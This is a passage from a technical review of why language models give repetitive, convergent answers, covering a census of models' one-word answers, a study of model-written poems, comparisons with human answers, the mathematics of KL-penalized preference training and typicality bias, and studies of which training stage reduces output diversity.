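Models still agreed without the one-word limit, and the first tree they named was an oak 95 per cent of the time. In some categories, though, the limit affected which name was most common. The most common painter was Picasso in one-word answers but van Gogh when models could write freely.

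Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given everyone else's:

surprisal of an answer = −log₂ [(c + 1) ÷ (N + V)]

Here c is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is their total number of answers in the category, and V is the number of different answers given. The added 1 keeps the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer. A model's score is the average surprisal of all its answers, and each extra point means that its answers are typically half as likely among the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 the highest, 5.30.

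A model can get a high score either by having unusual favourites or by varying its answers. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight sessions, while most models preferred cheddar, so its answer was unusual but did not vary. WizardLM-2, an open model, got its high score mostly by varying its answers. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, the model's score fell from 3.04 to 0.94, the lowest of any model in that run.

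That rerun also showed that 47 of the 105 services ignored the temperature setting, including the services for all the Claude models and all GPT models from GPT-5 on. Experiments that report a temperature of 1.0 for such models may therefore not have controlled the temperature.

Newer models were not consistently more or less conventional. Scores fell over successive GPT releases, from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and also over successive Gemini, Grok and Qwen releases. Claude scores fell up to and including Opus 4.5, but some later models scored higher, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. Across six major developers, scores declined slightly overall, but the decline was no longer statistically significant when Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones.

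Most models gave more conventional answers when they reasoned first. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, and 22 of them gave more surprising answers without it. Their average score was 2.10 without reasoning and 1.54 with their default settings.

A model that always says "oak" when asked to name a tree might still produce varied business ideas. The census is strong evidence that models tend to give the same answers when a category has an obvious example, but weaker evidence about tasks that have none.

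### A million poems

Poems leave a model far more freedom than a one-word answer. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had each of 19 open models write a prompt for every combination. They gave all 70,680 prompts to 16 of the models, which wrote about 1.1 million poems. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the poems show which habits persist when the subject and wording change, rather than when the same prompt is repeated.

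Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, whatever the subject. Other words and phrases were characteristic of one model or family. "Quiet" appeared in 66 per cent of the poems by GPT-OSS 20B. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53 per cent of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2 per cent. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8 per cent of their poems with "in twilight's hush". All the models were therefore repetitive, but partly in different ways, and an average similarity score would not show these differences.

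Every model used at least 9,817 different rhyming pairs, counting only rhymes between nearby lines. But the most common 1 per cent of pairs made up between 31 and 50 per cent of each model's rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can produce many rhymes but seldom use most of them, so they call the models lazy.

A set of 1,442 published poems from the Poetry Foundation provides a rough comparison with people. In these poems, the most common 1 per cent of rhyming pairs made up 12 per cent of the rhymes, and the most common 1 per cent of content words made up 25 per cent of word occurrences. For the models, the share for words was 46 to 62 per cent.

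The human collection was much smaller, which exaggerates this gap. Larger collections contain more rare words, so the top 1 per cent includes more words and covers more of the text. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the top 1 per cent would cover 49 per cent of a text with 5,000 different words and 60 per cent of one with 50,000. Published poets are also probably more inventive than most people who might be asked for a poem.

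### Whether people would agree as often

People asked for a metaphor about time might also choose a river, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting crowd workers' answers to three prompts, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a human sample, the similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* show how concentrated models' answers are but not whether people's answers are more varied.

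*NoveltyBench* includes answers from eight of its authors to each of the 100 prompts the team wrote. Their answers were more varied than eight separate answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, the eight people named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. When asked to name a grey filly, GPT-4o suggested variations on Silver Mist and Luna Mist, while the people's suggestions included Oolong, Maximus and Greg.

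Zhang and colleagues expected the eight people to give less varied answers than people in general, because they all worked or studied at the same university. But the eight also knew they were building a test of diversity, which may have encouraged unusual answers. When the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one each time, all three were about as varied as the eight people. As with product ideas, the models lacked variety between sessions rather than within one.

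The census includes a larger comparison, with lists that American undergraduates wrote around 2004. Parikh took the first item each student listed in a category. In 18 of 20 categories the models' answers were more concentrated than the students', and the most common answer made up an average of 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. Among trees, 31 per cent of students listed oak first. Among fruits, 14 per cent listed oranges first, while oranges made up 3 of the models' 828 answers. The clearest exception was countries, where 66 per cent of students listed the United States first and the models named it twice in 820 answers.

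The gap was as large when each model counted only once. In 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer made up 75 per cent of the models' answers and 34 per cent of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many items as they could and the models gave only one. Still, it is the best evidence from repeated prompts that a group of models is less varied than a group of people.

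Similar answers to a repeated prompt don't show that a model is less varied than one person. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person asked repeatedly to name the best car will probably keep giving the same answer, and that users may want the same consistency from a model. The difference is that many people ask the same model, so they all get the same answer.

Repeated prompts also reveal little about why models have these favourites. Parikh tested whether models simply choose common words. In only 14 of 96 categories, the favourite was the word that appears most often in text, out of all the words the models gave. If models chose words in proportion to their frequency in text, the favourites would have made up 12 per cent of answers on average, but they made up 63 per cent. The favourites could still come from the training text, because how often a word appears in text differs from how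 often people give it as an example of, say, a tree. In the census, the most conventional models were mostly heavily post-trained assistants from large companies, but size, age and post-training varied together across the sample, so comparing finished models doesn't isolate the cause either.

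## Why training favours a few answers

Several researchers have worked out mathematically what each stage of training would produce if it succeeded completely, to explain why language models give the same few answers. In their analyses, training on text prediction alone gives no extra weight to common answers, but training on rewards often does.

### Matching the training text

Let p(y) be the share of cases in which answer y follows a given request in the training text, and q(y) the probability that the model gives it. Text prediction minimizes the average loss

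L(q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which training can't change. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) ÷ q(y)]

The divergence between the text's distribution, p, and the model's, q, is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so perfect training makes q equal to p. If 40 per cent of the products in the text are laundry hampers, the model proposes a hamper 40 per cent of the time. Training does not preserve the division between authors, and Deng and colleagues blame this loss for the similarity of separate sessions.

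Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI*, argue that models also lose some of the spread in the pooled data. They asked ChatGPT to predict the incomes of 6,041 Americans. Given only age, race and gender, its predictions varied far less than the real incomes, and they varied more when it also had each person's occupation and past earnings. Xie and Xie explain the effect of added detail with a standard identity, in which Y is the output and C the specific context:

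Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | C]) + E[Var(Y | C)]

More specific prompts add the first term, the variation between contexts. Varied personas work in the same way.

The identity doesn't explain why the vague prompt gave so little variation. A model that drew incomes at random from the true distribution for each age, race and gender would reproduce the full spread without further details in the prompt. ChatGPT gave almost everyone in a group the same figure, near the group's average, as if it had been asked for a best guess. Xie and Xie attribute the lost variation to models' limited capacity and to temperatures below 1. But ChatGPT had also been through preference training, and they did not separate its effect from those of capacity and temperature.

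### The optimum of preference training

A model trained only to maximize its average reward should give the highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖p₀)

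Here p is now the model in training, p₀ the starting model and r(y) the reward for answer y. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL term and combining the sums gives

J(p) = −β Σ p(y) log [p(y) ÷ (p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The expression in round brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into one:

p*(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

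The objective then becomes

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*)

The first term is fixed and the KL divergence can't be negative, so the objective is highest when p equals p*. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

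For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

p*(a) ÷ p*(b) = [p₀(a) ÷ p₀(b)] × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Whether training narrows a model therefore depends on how lopsided the starting model is, how the rewards differ, and how large β is. The formula holds when the model can represent the optimum and training reaches it.

### When raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a different team from the one behind NoveltyBench, trace the narrowing to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. If raters share this typicality bias, the reward has two parts:

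r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p₀(y)

The first part is the answer's real merit. The second uses the answer's probability under a base model as a measure of how familiar it is, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β)

Among answers of equal merit the last factor is the same for all, so training raises their old probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Suppose a model starts with four equally good product ideas:

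| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry hamper | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Desk lamp | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Blender | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Bicycle lock | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Chance that two fresh sessions agree | 0.30 | 0.49 |

This is the same as applying a temperature of one-third to whole answers. A slight preference for familiar text is enough to break the tie, even if the raters don't think the hamper is a better product.

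The same calculation applies to agreement between models. If a second model starts with the same four probabilities and gets the same training, the chance that the two models agree also rises from 0.30 to 0.49. But if it starts with those probabilities in reverse order, the chance falls from 0.20 to less than 0.06. Typicality bias therefore makes models agree more only if they already shared favourites before this training, as they might after learning from much the same web pages.

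When a prompt asks for a list, the "answer" in the formula is the whole list. Training can then concentrate probability on one typical list whose items are all different. This would lower between-session diversity without lowering within-session diversity.

### Estimating the bias

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each answer they calculated the average log-probability per token under a base model, and then tested how well the difference predicted which answer raters found more helpful. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which is also common in preference training:

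P(a preferred to b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base model GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An α of 0.57 means that raters prefer an answer about 64 per cent of the time when its average log-probability is 1 higher than the other answer's. Across all 28,283 pairs, controlling for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

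These figures need converting before they can be used in the power 1 + α/β, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer and the researchers measured the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent α is 0.0057. With a β of 0.1, the power would be only 1.06, and the effective number in the product example would stay at 3.6. With a β of 0.001, the power would be 6.7, and the effective number would fall to 1.5. So the estimates support a bias in the predicted direction, but they don't show that it is strong enough to cause the narrowing seen in real models.

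Matching answers on correctness also does not control for their other merits. A clearer or better organized answer may be both more probable and more helpful, and the regression's estimate of the preference for familiar text would then include some preference for clarity. The researchers' check on four other preference datasets is weaker still. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs, but most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, and in one of them GPT-4 chose the preferred answers.

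When models supply the preferences, their own biases matter. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, judge pairs of short stories at each stage of training. The OLMo-2 base model slightly preferred predictable stories. A difference of 1 in average log-probability between two stories raised its preference for the more predictable one by about 6 percentage points, less than half the effect among HelpSteer's human raters. The Zephyr base model leaned slightly the other way, though not significantly. Post-training did not raise any judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one point when the question was which story was better. With only ten story prompts, the experiment could have missed an increase of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. Even so, it gives little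 support to the idea that trained judges pass on an ever stronger preference for predictable stories, and it does not bear on human raters.

Raters' preferences can also narrow a model's output even when the raters have no bias towards familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, which scores each answer by how many rivals it beats on average. Suppose three equally large groups of raters each have a different favourite among four products, but all rank the fourth, a hamper, second. The hamper wins, although it is no group's favourite.

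*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) directly tests whether training has the effect of raising the model's probabilities to a power. It compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning, finds the power that brings the earlier distribution closest to the later one, and calculates how much of the original distance between the two this removes. If the fit is poor, training has changed the distribution in some other way.

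### Targets with one dominant answer

The optimum can be narrow even without typicality bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings can produce a dominant answer whatever raters prefer.

Suppose two answers are equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1. If β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the one with the higher reward ends up e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a number with 44 digits. Hardly anyone would care about a 0.1 difference in reward between two product ideas, and a reward model could easily produce one by mistake.

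When the rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers to a mathematics problem, the exponential factor is 1, and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the starting model, whatever the value of β. If one correct answer is fifteen times as likely as the other in the starting model, it is also fifteen times as likely at the optimum. This is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests, because equal rewards only preserve an imbalance that already exists.

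When both rewards and starting probabilities differ, β decides which answer dominates. In one of the paper's simulations, the more familiar of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and a starting log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. They are equally likely at the optimum only if

β = (1 − 0.75) ÷ (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.13

A larger β favours the familiar answer and a smaller one favours the better answer.

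A popular explanation blames the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, KL(p‖p₀), has a reputation for picking out one peak of a distribution, and the reverse order, KL(p₀‖p), for covering all of them. That intuition comes from fitting something simple, such as a single bell curve, to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks in either direction. With KL(p₀‖p) as the penalty, the optimum is

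p*(y) = β p₀(y) ÷ (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their old ratio, and a small β again concentrates probability on the best-rewarded answer. The direction still affects how far this goes. For the two equally likely answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, this penalty gives a split of 99.5 to 0.5 per cent at a β of 0.001. That is a ratio of 200, which is severe but nowhere near e¹⁰⁰. At a β of 0.1 the two penalties give almost the same result, 71 to 29 and 73 to 27.

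### Why nonzero probability is not enough

The usual KL penalty guarantees that any answer with some probability at the start still has some at the optimum, because e^(r/β) is always positive. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use a guarantee of this kind to argue that such penalties prevent mode collapse in a model that generates faulty reasoning steps.

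The guarantee rules out a probability of exactly zero but sets no useful minimum. An answer that is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than its rival will never appear in practice. Even mild sharpening can keep an answer from appearing in a reasonable number of samples. In the product example, the probability of the bicycle lock falls from 0.10 to 0.01, which raises the chance that it never appears in 50 fresh sessions from about 0.5 per cent to 60 per cent.

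GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the rewards so that the optimum itself is varied. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), takes the most familiar answer above a quality threshold as an anchor, z. Every other answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β [log p₀(z) − log p₀(y)]

Substituting this into the optimum cancels p₀(y), so all the good answers become equally likely. When β is 0.001, for example, the bicycle lock would need a reward only 0.0014 higher than the hamper's.

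But the method equalizes the probabilities of texts, and many texts can express the same idea. If there are five times as many good descriptions of the hamper as of the bicycle lock, the hamper is still five times as likely.

The researchers tried MARA on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, training it on user requests with a reward model scoring its answers. On creative test questions, the starting model gave 4.0 distinct answers per prompt. It gave 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.1 or 4.6 after MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so ordinary training caused no clear loss on this measure, and only the higher MARA score suggests a gain. On an embedding-based score, ordinary training reduced diversity from 0.22 to 0.19, and MARA did no better.

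### Collapse on the way to the optimum

In a simpler experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to print either 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers earned the same reward, 1, if they were in the right format. They repeated this with several values of β. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up printing only one number, usually the 1 it had preferred at the start.

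Both numbers earned the same reward, so at the optimum they would have kept their old ratio. Something in the training process must have made the imbalance worse.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They study a model that simply chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and has one adjustable score for each. Training raises the average reward by following its gradient in infinitely small steps, with no KL penalty. The ratio of two probabilities then changes at the rate

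d/dt log(pᵢ ÷ pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

where aᵢ is the reward for outcome i minus the current average reward. Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its own probability, because the model tries common outcomes more often and so gets more reward for them. If two outcomes are equally good and both better than average, the more common one gains faster, which makes it more common still. Even a better outcome can lose ground for a while. Suppose a model gives a reward of 0.9 to an idea it proposes 60 per cent of the time, 1 to an idea it proposes 10 per cent of the time, and 0 to everything else. The first idea initially gets more than four times the push of the second.

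When correct answers earn equal rewards, the imbalance between them grows only while the model still gives worse answers, so Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards needs a qualification. If every outcome has the same reward, none is better than average and the probabilities don't change. Suppose a model starts with 50 per cent wrong answers and divides the rest 60 to 40 between two correct ones. Solving the equation for this case gives a split of 83 to 17 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1 per cent, and 93 to 7 when they reach 0.1 per cent. This fits the experiment with 1 and 2 well, in which the model also had to learn the format.

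They also say that a KL penalty only opposes the collapse. But when rewards are equal, the penalized objective is highest at the original ratio, so in theory training should return to that ratio if it runs long enough. A small β makes that pull very weak, and real training stops early. The two theories are therefore compatible, since one describes where training would eventually settle and the other describes how the ratio changes before then.

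Another possible cause, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a real model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Suppose a model that gives varied answers can get only 99 per cent of them right, while one that always gives the same answer gets 100 per cent. If that answer had a starting probability of 0.1, the repetitive model's KL divergence from the starting model is log 10, or about 2.3. With a β of 0.1, the resulting penalty is 0.23, far more than the 0.01 gained in reward, so the varied model scores higher if it has stayed close to the starting model. With a β of 0.001, the penalty is only 0.0023 and the repetitive model scores higher. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

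### Dividing the reward by how common an outcome is

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues derive is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. Common outcomes then lose their advantage, and the probabilities settle at

pᵢ = rᵢ ÷ Σ rₖ

Equally good outcomes become equally likely, and an outcome with twice the reward of another becomes twice as likely. The software samples a group of answers to each prompt and estimates each outcome's probability from how often it occurs in the group.

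The method avoids MARA's problem with different wordings because it counts outcomes. In one test, a program moving through a grid could reach either of two goals for the same reward, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. Ordinary training sent nearly all attempts to the first goal, whereas the corrected version reached both about equally often. Making every path equally likely would still have sent 83 per cent of attempts to the first goal.

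Language models trained with the correction also found many more of the valid answers to puzzles that have several. The comparison is with GRPO, the standard method that the researchers modified:

| Share of valid answers found | GRPO | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that match a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit observations | 10% | 61% |

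A program can tell exactly whether two answers to these puzzles are the same, but for product ideas somebody would first have to define when two descriptions count as one outcome. Small groups also give poor estimates. With four answers per group, the score on the causal puzzles was only 18 per cent.

The target also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 give a ratio of three to one, but adding 1 to both reduces it to about 1.5 to one. This matters for creative work, where a reward model's scores often have no natural zero. The KL-penalized optimum doesn't have this problem because it depends only on differences between rewards.

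Karouzos and colleagues found large losses of diversity at the supervised fine-tuning stage, before any reward is involved, so none of these theories of reward explains them. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match example answers, so it should narrow the model's output when the examples are less varied than that output and widen it when they are more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports shifts in both directions, depending on the model and the dataset.

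## Which stage of training narrows the output

Early evidence suggested that preference training narrows the output. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both when it summarized the same text repeatedly and when it summarized different texts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that they found no meaningful difference on general instructions. West and Potts, in *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity* (2025), found that base models did better than post-trained ones on tasks that call for unpredictable answers.

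To find which stage of training narrowed a model's output, researchers need the versions saved after each stage, not just the base and finished models. Most companies keep the intermediate versions private. Two studies from 2026 used open models whose developers had published them, and reached conflicting conclusions about where the narrowness comes from.

### Diversity after each stage

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming and stories. They drew 16 separate answers to each prompt, so the scores measure between-session diversity. Their main score is the mean cosine distance between embeddings of the final answers, excluding any reasoning.

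The models belong to three lines that start from the same base model. The developers fine-tuned the Think line, which reasons before it answers, on 2.3 million examples written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They fine-tuned the Instruct line, which answers directly, on 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

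The table gives the change in diversity at each stage for five sets of prompts, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| | Think: fine-tuning | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested values | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
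| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

The finished Think model kept 38 per cent of the base model's diversity and the finished Instruct model 34 per cent. The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent on average.

The Think and Instruct lines used the same methods in the same order, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data largely determine when diversity disappears. But the two lines are not independent, because the developers started Instruct fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. The Instruct model's 38 per cent loss of diversity is therefore the net result of a 62 per cent loss in the first round of fine-tuning and a partial recovery in the second, which used more varied examples. The recovery supports the view that the data matter, but it does not show how much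 diversity the base model would have lost if it had been fine-tuned only on the more varied examples.

The loss of diversity at each stage also varied by task, which the averages don't show. DPO removed a large share of the Instruct line's diversity on news summaries, algebra and questions about what a program will output. On stories and three other sets of open-ended requests, DPO removed only 2 to 15 per cent, while fine-tuning removed 47 to 65 per cent. Both lines lost most of their diversity at the fine-tuning stage on the tasks most like generating ideas.

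The Think line's stories became more varied in wording but much less varied in meaning. Most of that loss also came at fine-tuning, which reduced the distance between meanings from 0.54 to 0.24, and by the end of training it was 0.20. Over the whole line, the effective number of stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. However, GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in 97 per cent of comparisons, and some of the base model's variety may have come from incoherent or off-topic stories.

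RL-Zero's 93 per cent is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it looks, because most of these models hardly improved. The judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. After longer training on code, though, one variant's success rate on the HumanEval programming problems rose from 1.6 to 66.5 per cent. Its programs overall stayed as varied as the base model's, but the distance between correct programs fell from 0.12 to 0.07.

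### Fewer mistakes or fewer right answers

Some of the diversity lost in training was only variety among wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separate out this part on six tasks by also measuring diversity among correct answers alone. On GSM8K, the diversity score for all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, a drop of 0.121. For correct answers alone, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70 per cent of the lost diversity was therefore a narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from removing wrong ones.

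The split varies widely between tasks. For MBPP, another set of programming problems, the paper attributes 38 per cent of the loss of diversity to narrowing among correct answers. The distances it reports give 62 to 65 per cent, so the 38 per cent may be the share due to removing mistakes. A comparison of program structure also points to narrowing among correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think.

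The figure of less than 10 per cent for HumanEval is probably too low. The calculation includes only problems that a model answered correctly at least twice, and the base model solved very few. Its score therefore covers a small number of problems, probably mostly the easiest, which may have one obvious solution. The finished model's score covers nearly all the problems.

Repeated attempts are less useful when a model's correct answers are less diverse. Two of the models each solved about 49 per cent of algebra problems at the first attempt, but one's correct answers were twice as diverse as the other's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the more diverse model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7.

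The less diverse of these two was the Think model with its reasoning turned off, which Karouzos and colleagues included to test whether reasoning itself narrows the answers. They report that turning it off did not restore diversity in any task. This is roughly true of stories, where the distance rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the base model. But in their own figures, diversity about doubled on all three summarization tasks, in one case from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, so the added variety may have been of little use. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, most models also gave more surprising answers without reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to add to the narrowing on some tasks, even if training accounts for most of it.

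### Favourites in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the narrowness begins in pretraining and that later stages reveal and strengthen it. They first took the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and collected 50 answers to each from four open models after every stage of post-training. Two of the models are from the Olmo 3 family and two from Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute built on Llama 3.1. The table gives the mean similarity between answers to the same request:

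| | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The requests that drew the most uniform answers after fine-tuning were nearly the same as those that did so after the later stages. Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers had already converged before preference training began. This seems right for Olmo 3 but doubtful for Tulu 3, whose answers after fine-tuning were hardly more alike than answers that express different ideas, judging by Schaeffer and colleagues' baseline for the same embedding model. DPO then cut the mean distance between Tulu 3's answers by about a third, compared with about a seventh for Olmo 3. The comparison also includes no base model, so it can't show how much diversity fine-tuning removed.

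To test what fine-tuning adds, the researchers next trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 metaphors concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons under study. The researchers then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic from the trained model. On average, the most common comparison for a topic made up 39 per cent of the answers. The model most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow, language to a map and hope to a compass, and it could not have copied these comparisons from the 30 examples.

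They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training set. When they added the metaphor that was already most common for each topic, its average share of the answers rose from 39 to 69 per cent. When they added the sixth most common, it made up only 1 to 12 per cent of the answers. Implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich or doubt as a piece of old sushi, did not take hold from a single example. The sandwich metaphor took hold only when the training set contained five to seven copies of it.

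Fortier and colleagues say that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. The sandwich comparison contradicts this, since the model picked it up from seven copies, less than 1 per cent of the training set. Developers fine-tune on millions of examples, where a stock comparison could easily appear more than seven times. The model did not pick up the comparison from a single copy, which was a fairly strong test because training went over the examples 14 times.

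### Asking base models directly

Base models do not reliably follow requests, so Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the start of a sentence to complete. The plainest version announced a metaphor about time and then began "time is". Llama 3.1's completions were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text, each model settled on favourites:

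| | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

Llama 3.1 favors the river about as strongly as the finished models in Schaeffer and colleagues' data do. The three models also match on doubt and language, so some of the similarity between companies' models may come from pretraining.

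Example metaphors had a similar effect to the friendly opening, but it depended on the examples. After three well-worn metaphors, 82 per cent of the answers compared time to a river and 17 per cent to a thief. After three less familiar ones, the share for rivers fell to 27 per cent, and 71 per cent of the answers were spread over 26 comparisons other than these two. How narrow a base model's output looks therefore depends heavily on the prompt.

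It is also unclear how far these preferences come from human writing. Chatbots begin answers with "Sure! Happy to help.", and the training text of recent base models such as Olmo 3 includes instructions with answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest that such material may explain why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models to converge. Some of the preferences could therefore come from earlier, post-trained models. Fortier and colleagues did not trace the preferences in the training text, and in a preliminary analysis they could not predict which comparison a model would favour from its frequency in that text alone.

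### How far the two accounts conflict

Karouzos and colleagues measure how much variety is lost between the base model and the finished one, and Fortier and colleagues ask where the answers that remain common come from. Both could be right. If a base model compares time to a river in 40 per cent of its answers and post-training raises that to 90 per cent, the preference for the river came from pretraining, and post-training removed most of the alternatives. Typicality bias would have this effect.

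But sharpening of that kind never changes which answer is most common, and Fortier and colleagues found several cases where it did change. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1's most common answer went from a time machine to a photograph for nostalgia, from a bridge to a map for language, and from a light to a compass for hope. The base version of Olmo 3 7B called time a thief in 85 per cent of its answers, but the paper prints one answer from each of its three post-trained versions, and all three use a river. The prompts were not the same, which may account for some of these differences. Even so, fine-tuning probably affects which answer is most common, as well as how common it is.

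The studies also sampled with different settings. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, while Fortier and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The difference in temperature probably had only a small effect. The Olmo 3 base model's average distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32 with the settings its developers recommend, which include a temperature of 1.0. The choice of task probably matters more, since a metaphor about time has a famous answer and most story prompts do not.

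The most important difference is how the researchers prompted the base model. Karouzos and colleagues did not test their base model with an assistant-style opening. If such an opening had narrowed its stories as much as it narrowed Llama 3.1's metaphors, the base model would already have shown much of the loss of diversity that they attribute to fine-tuning.

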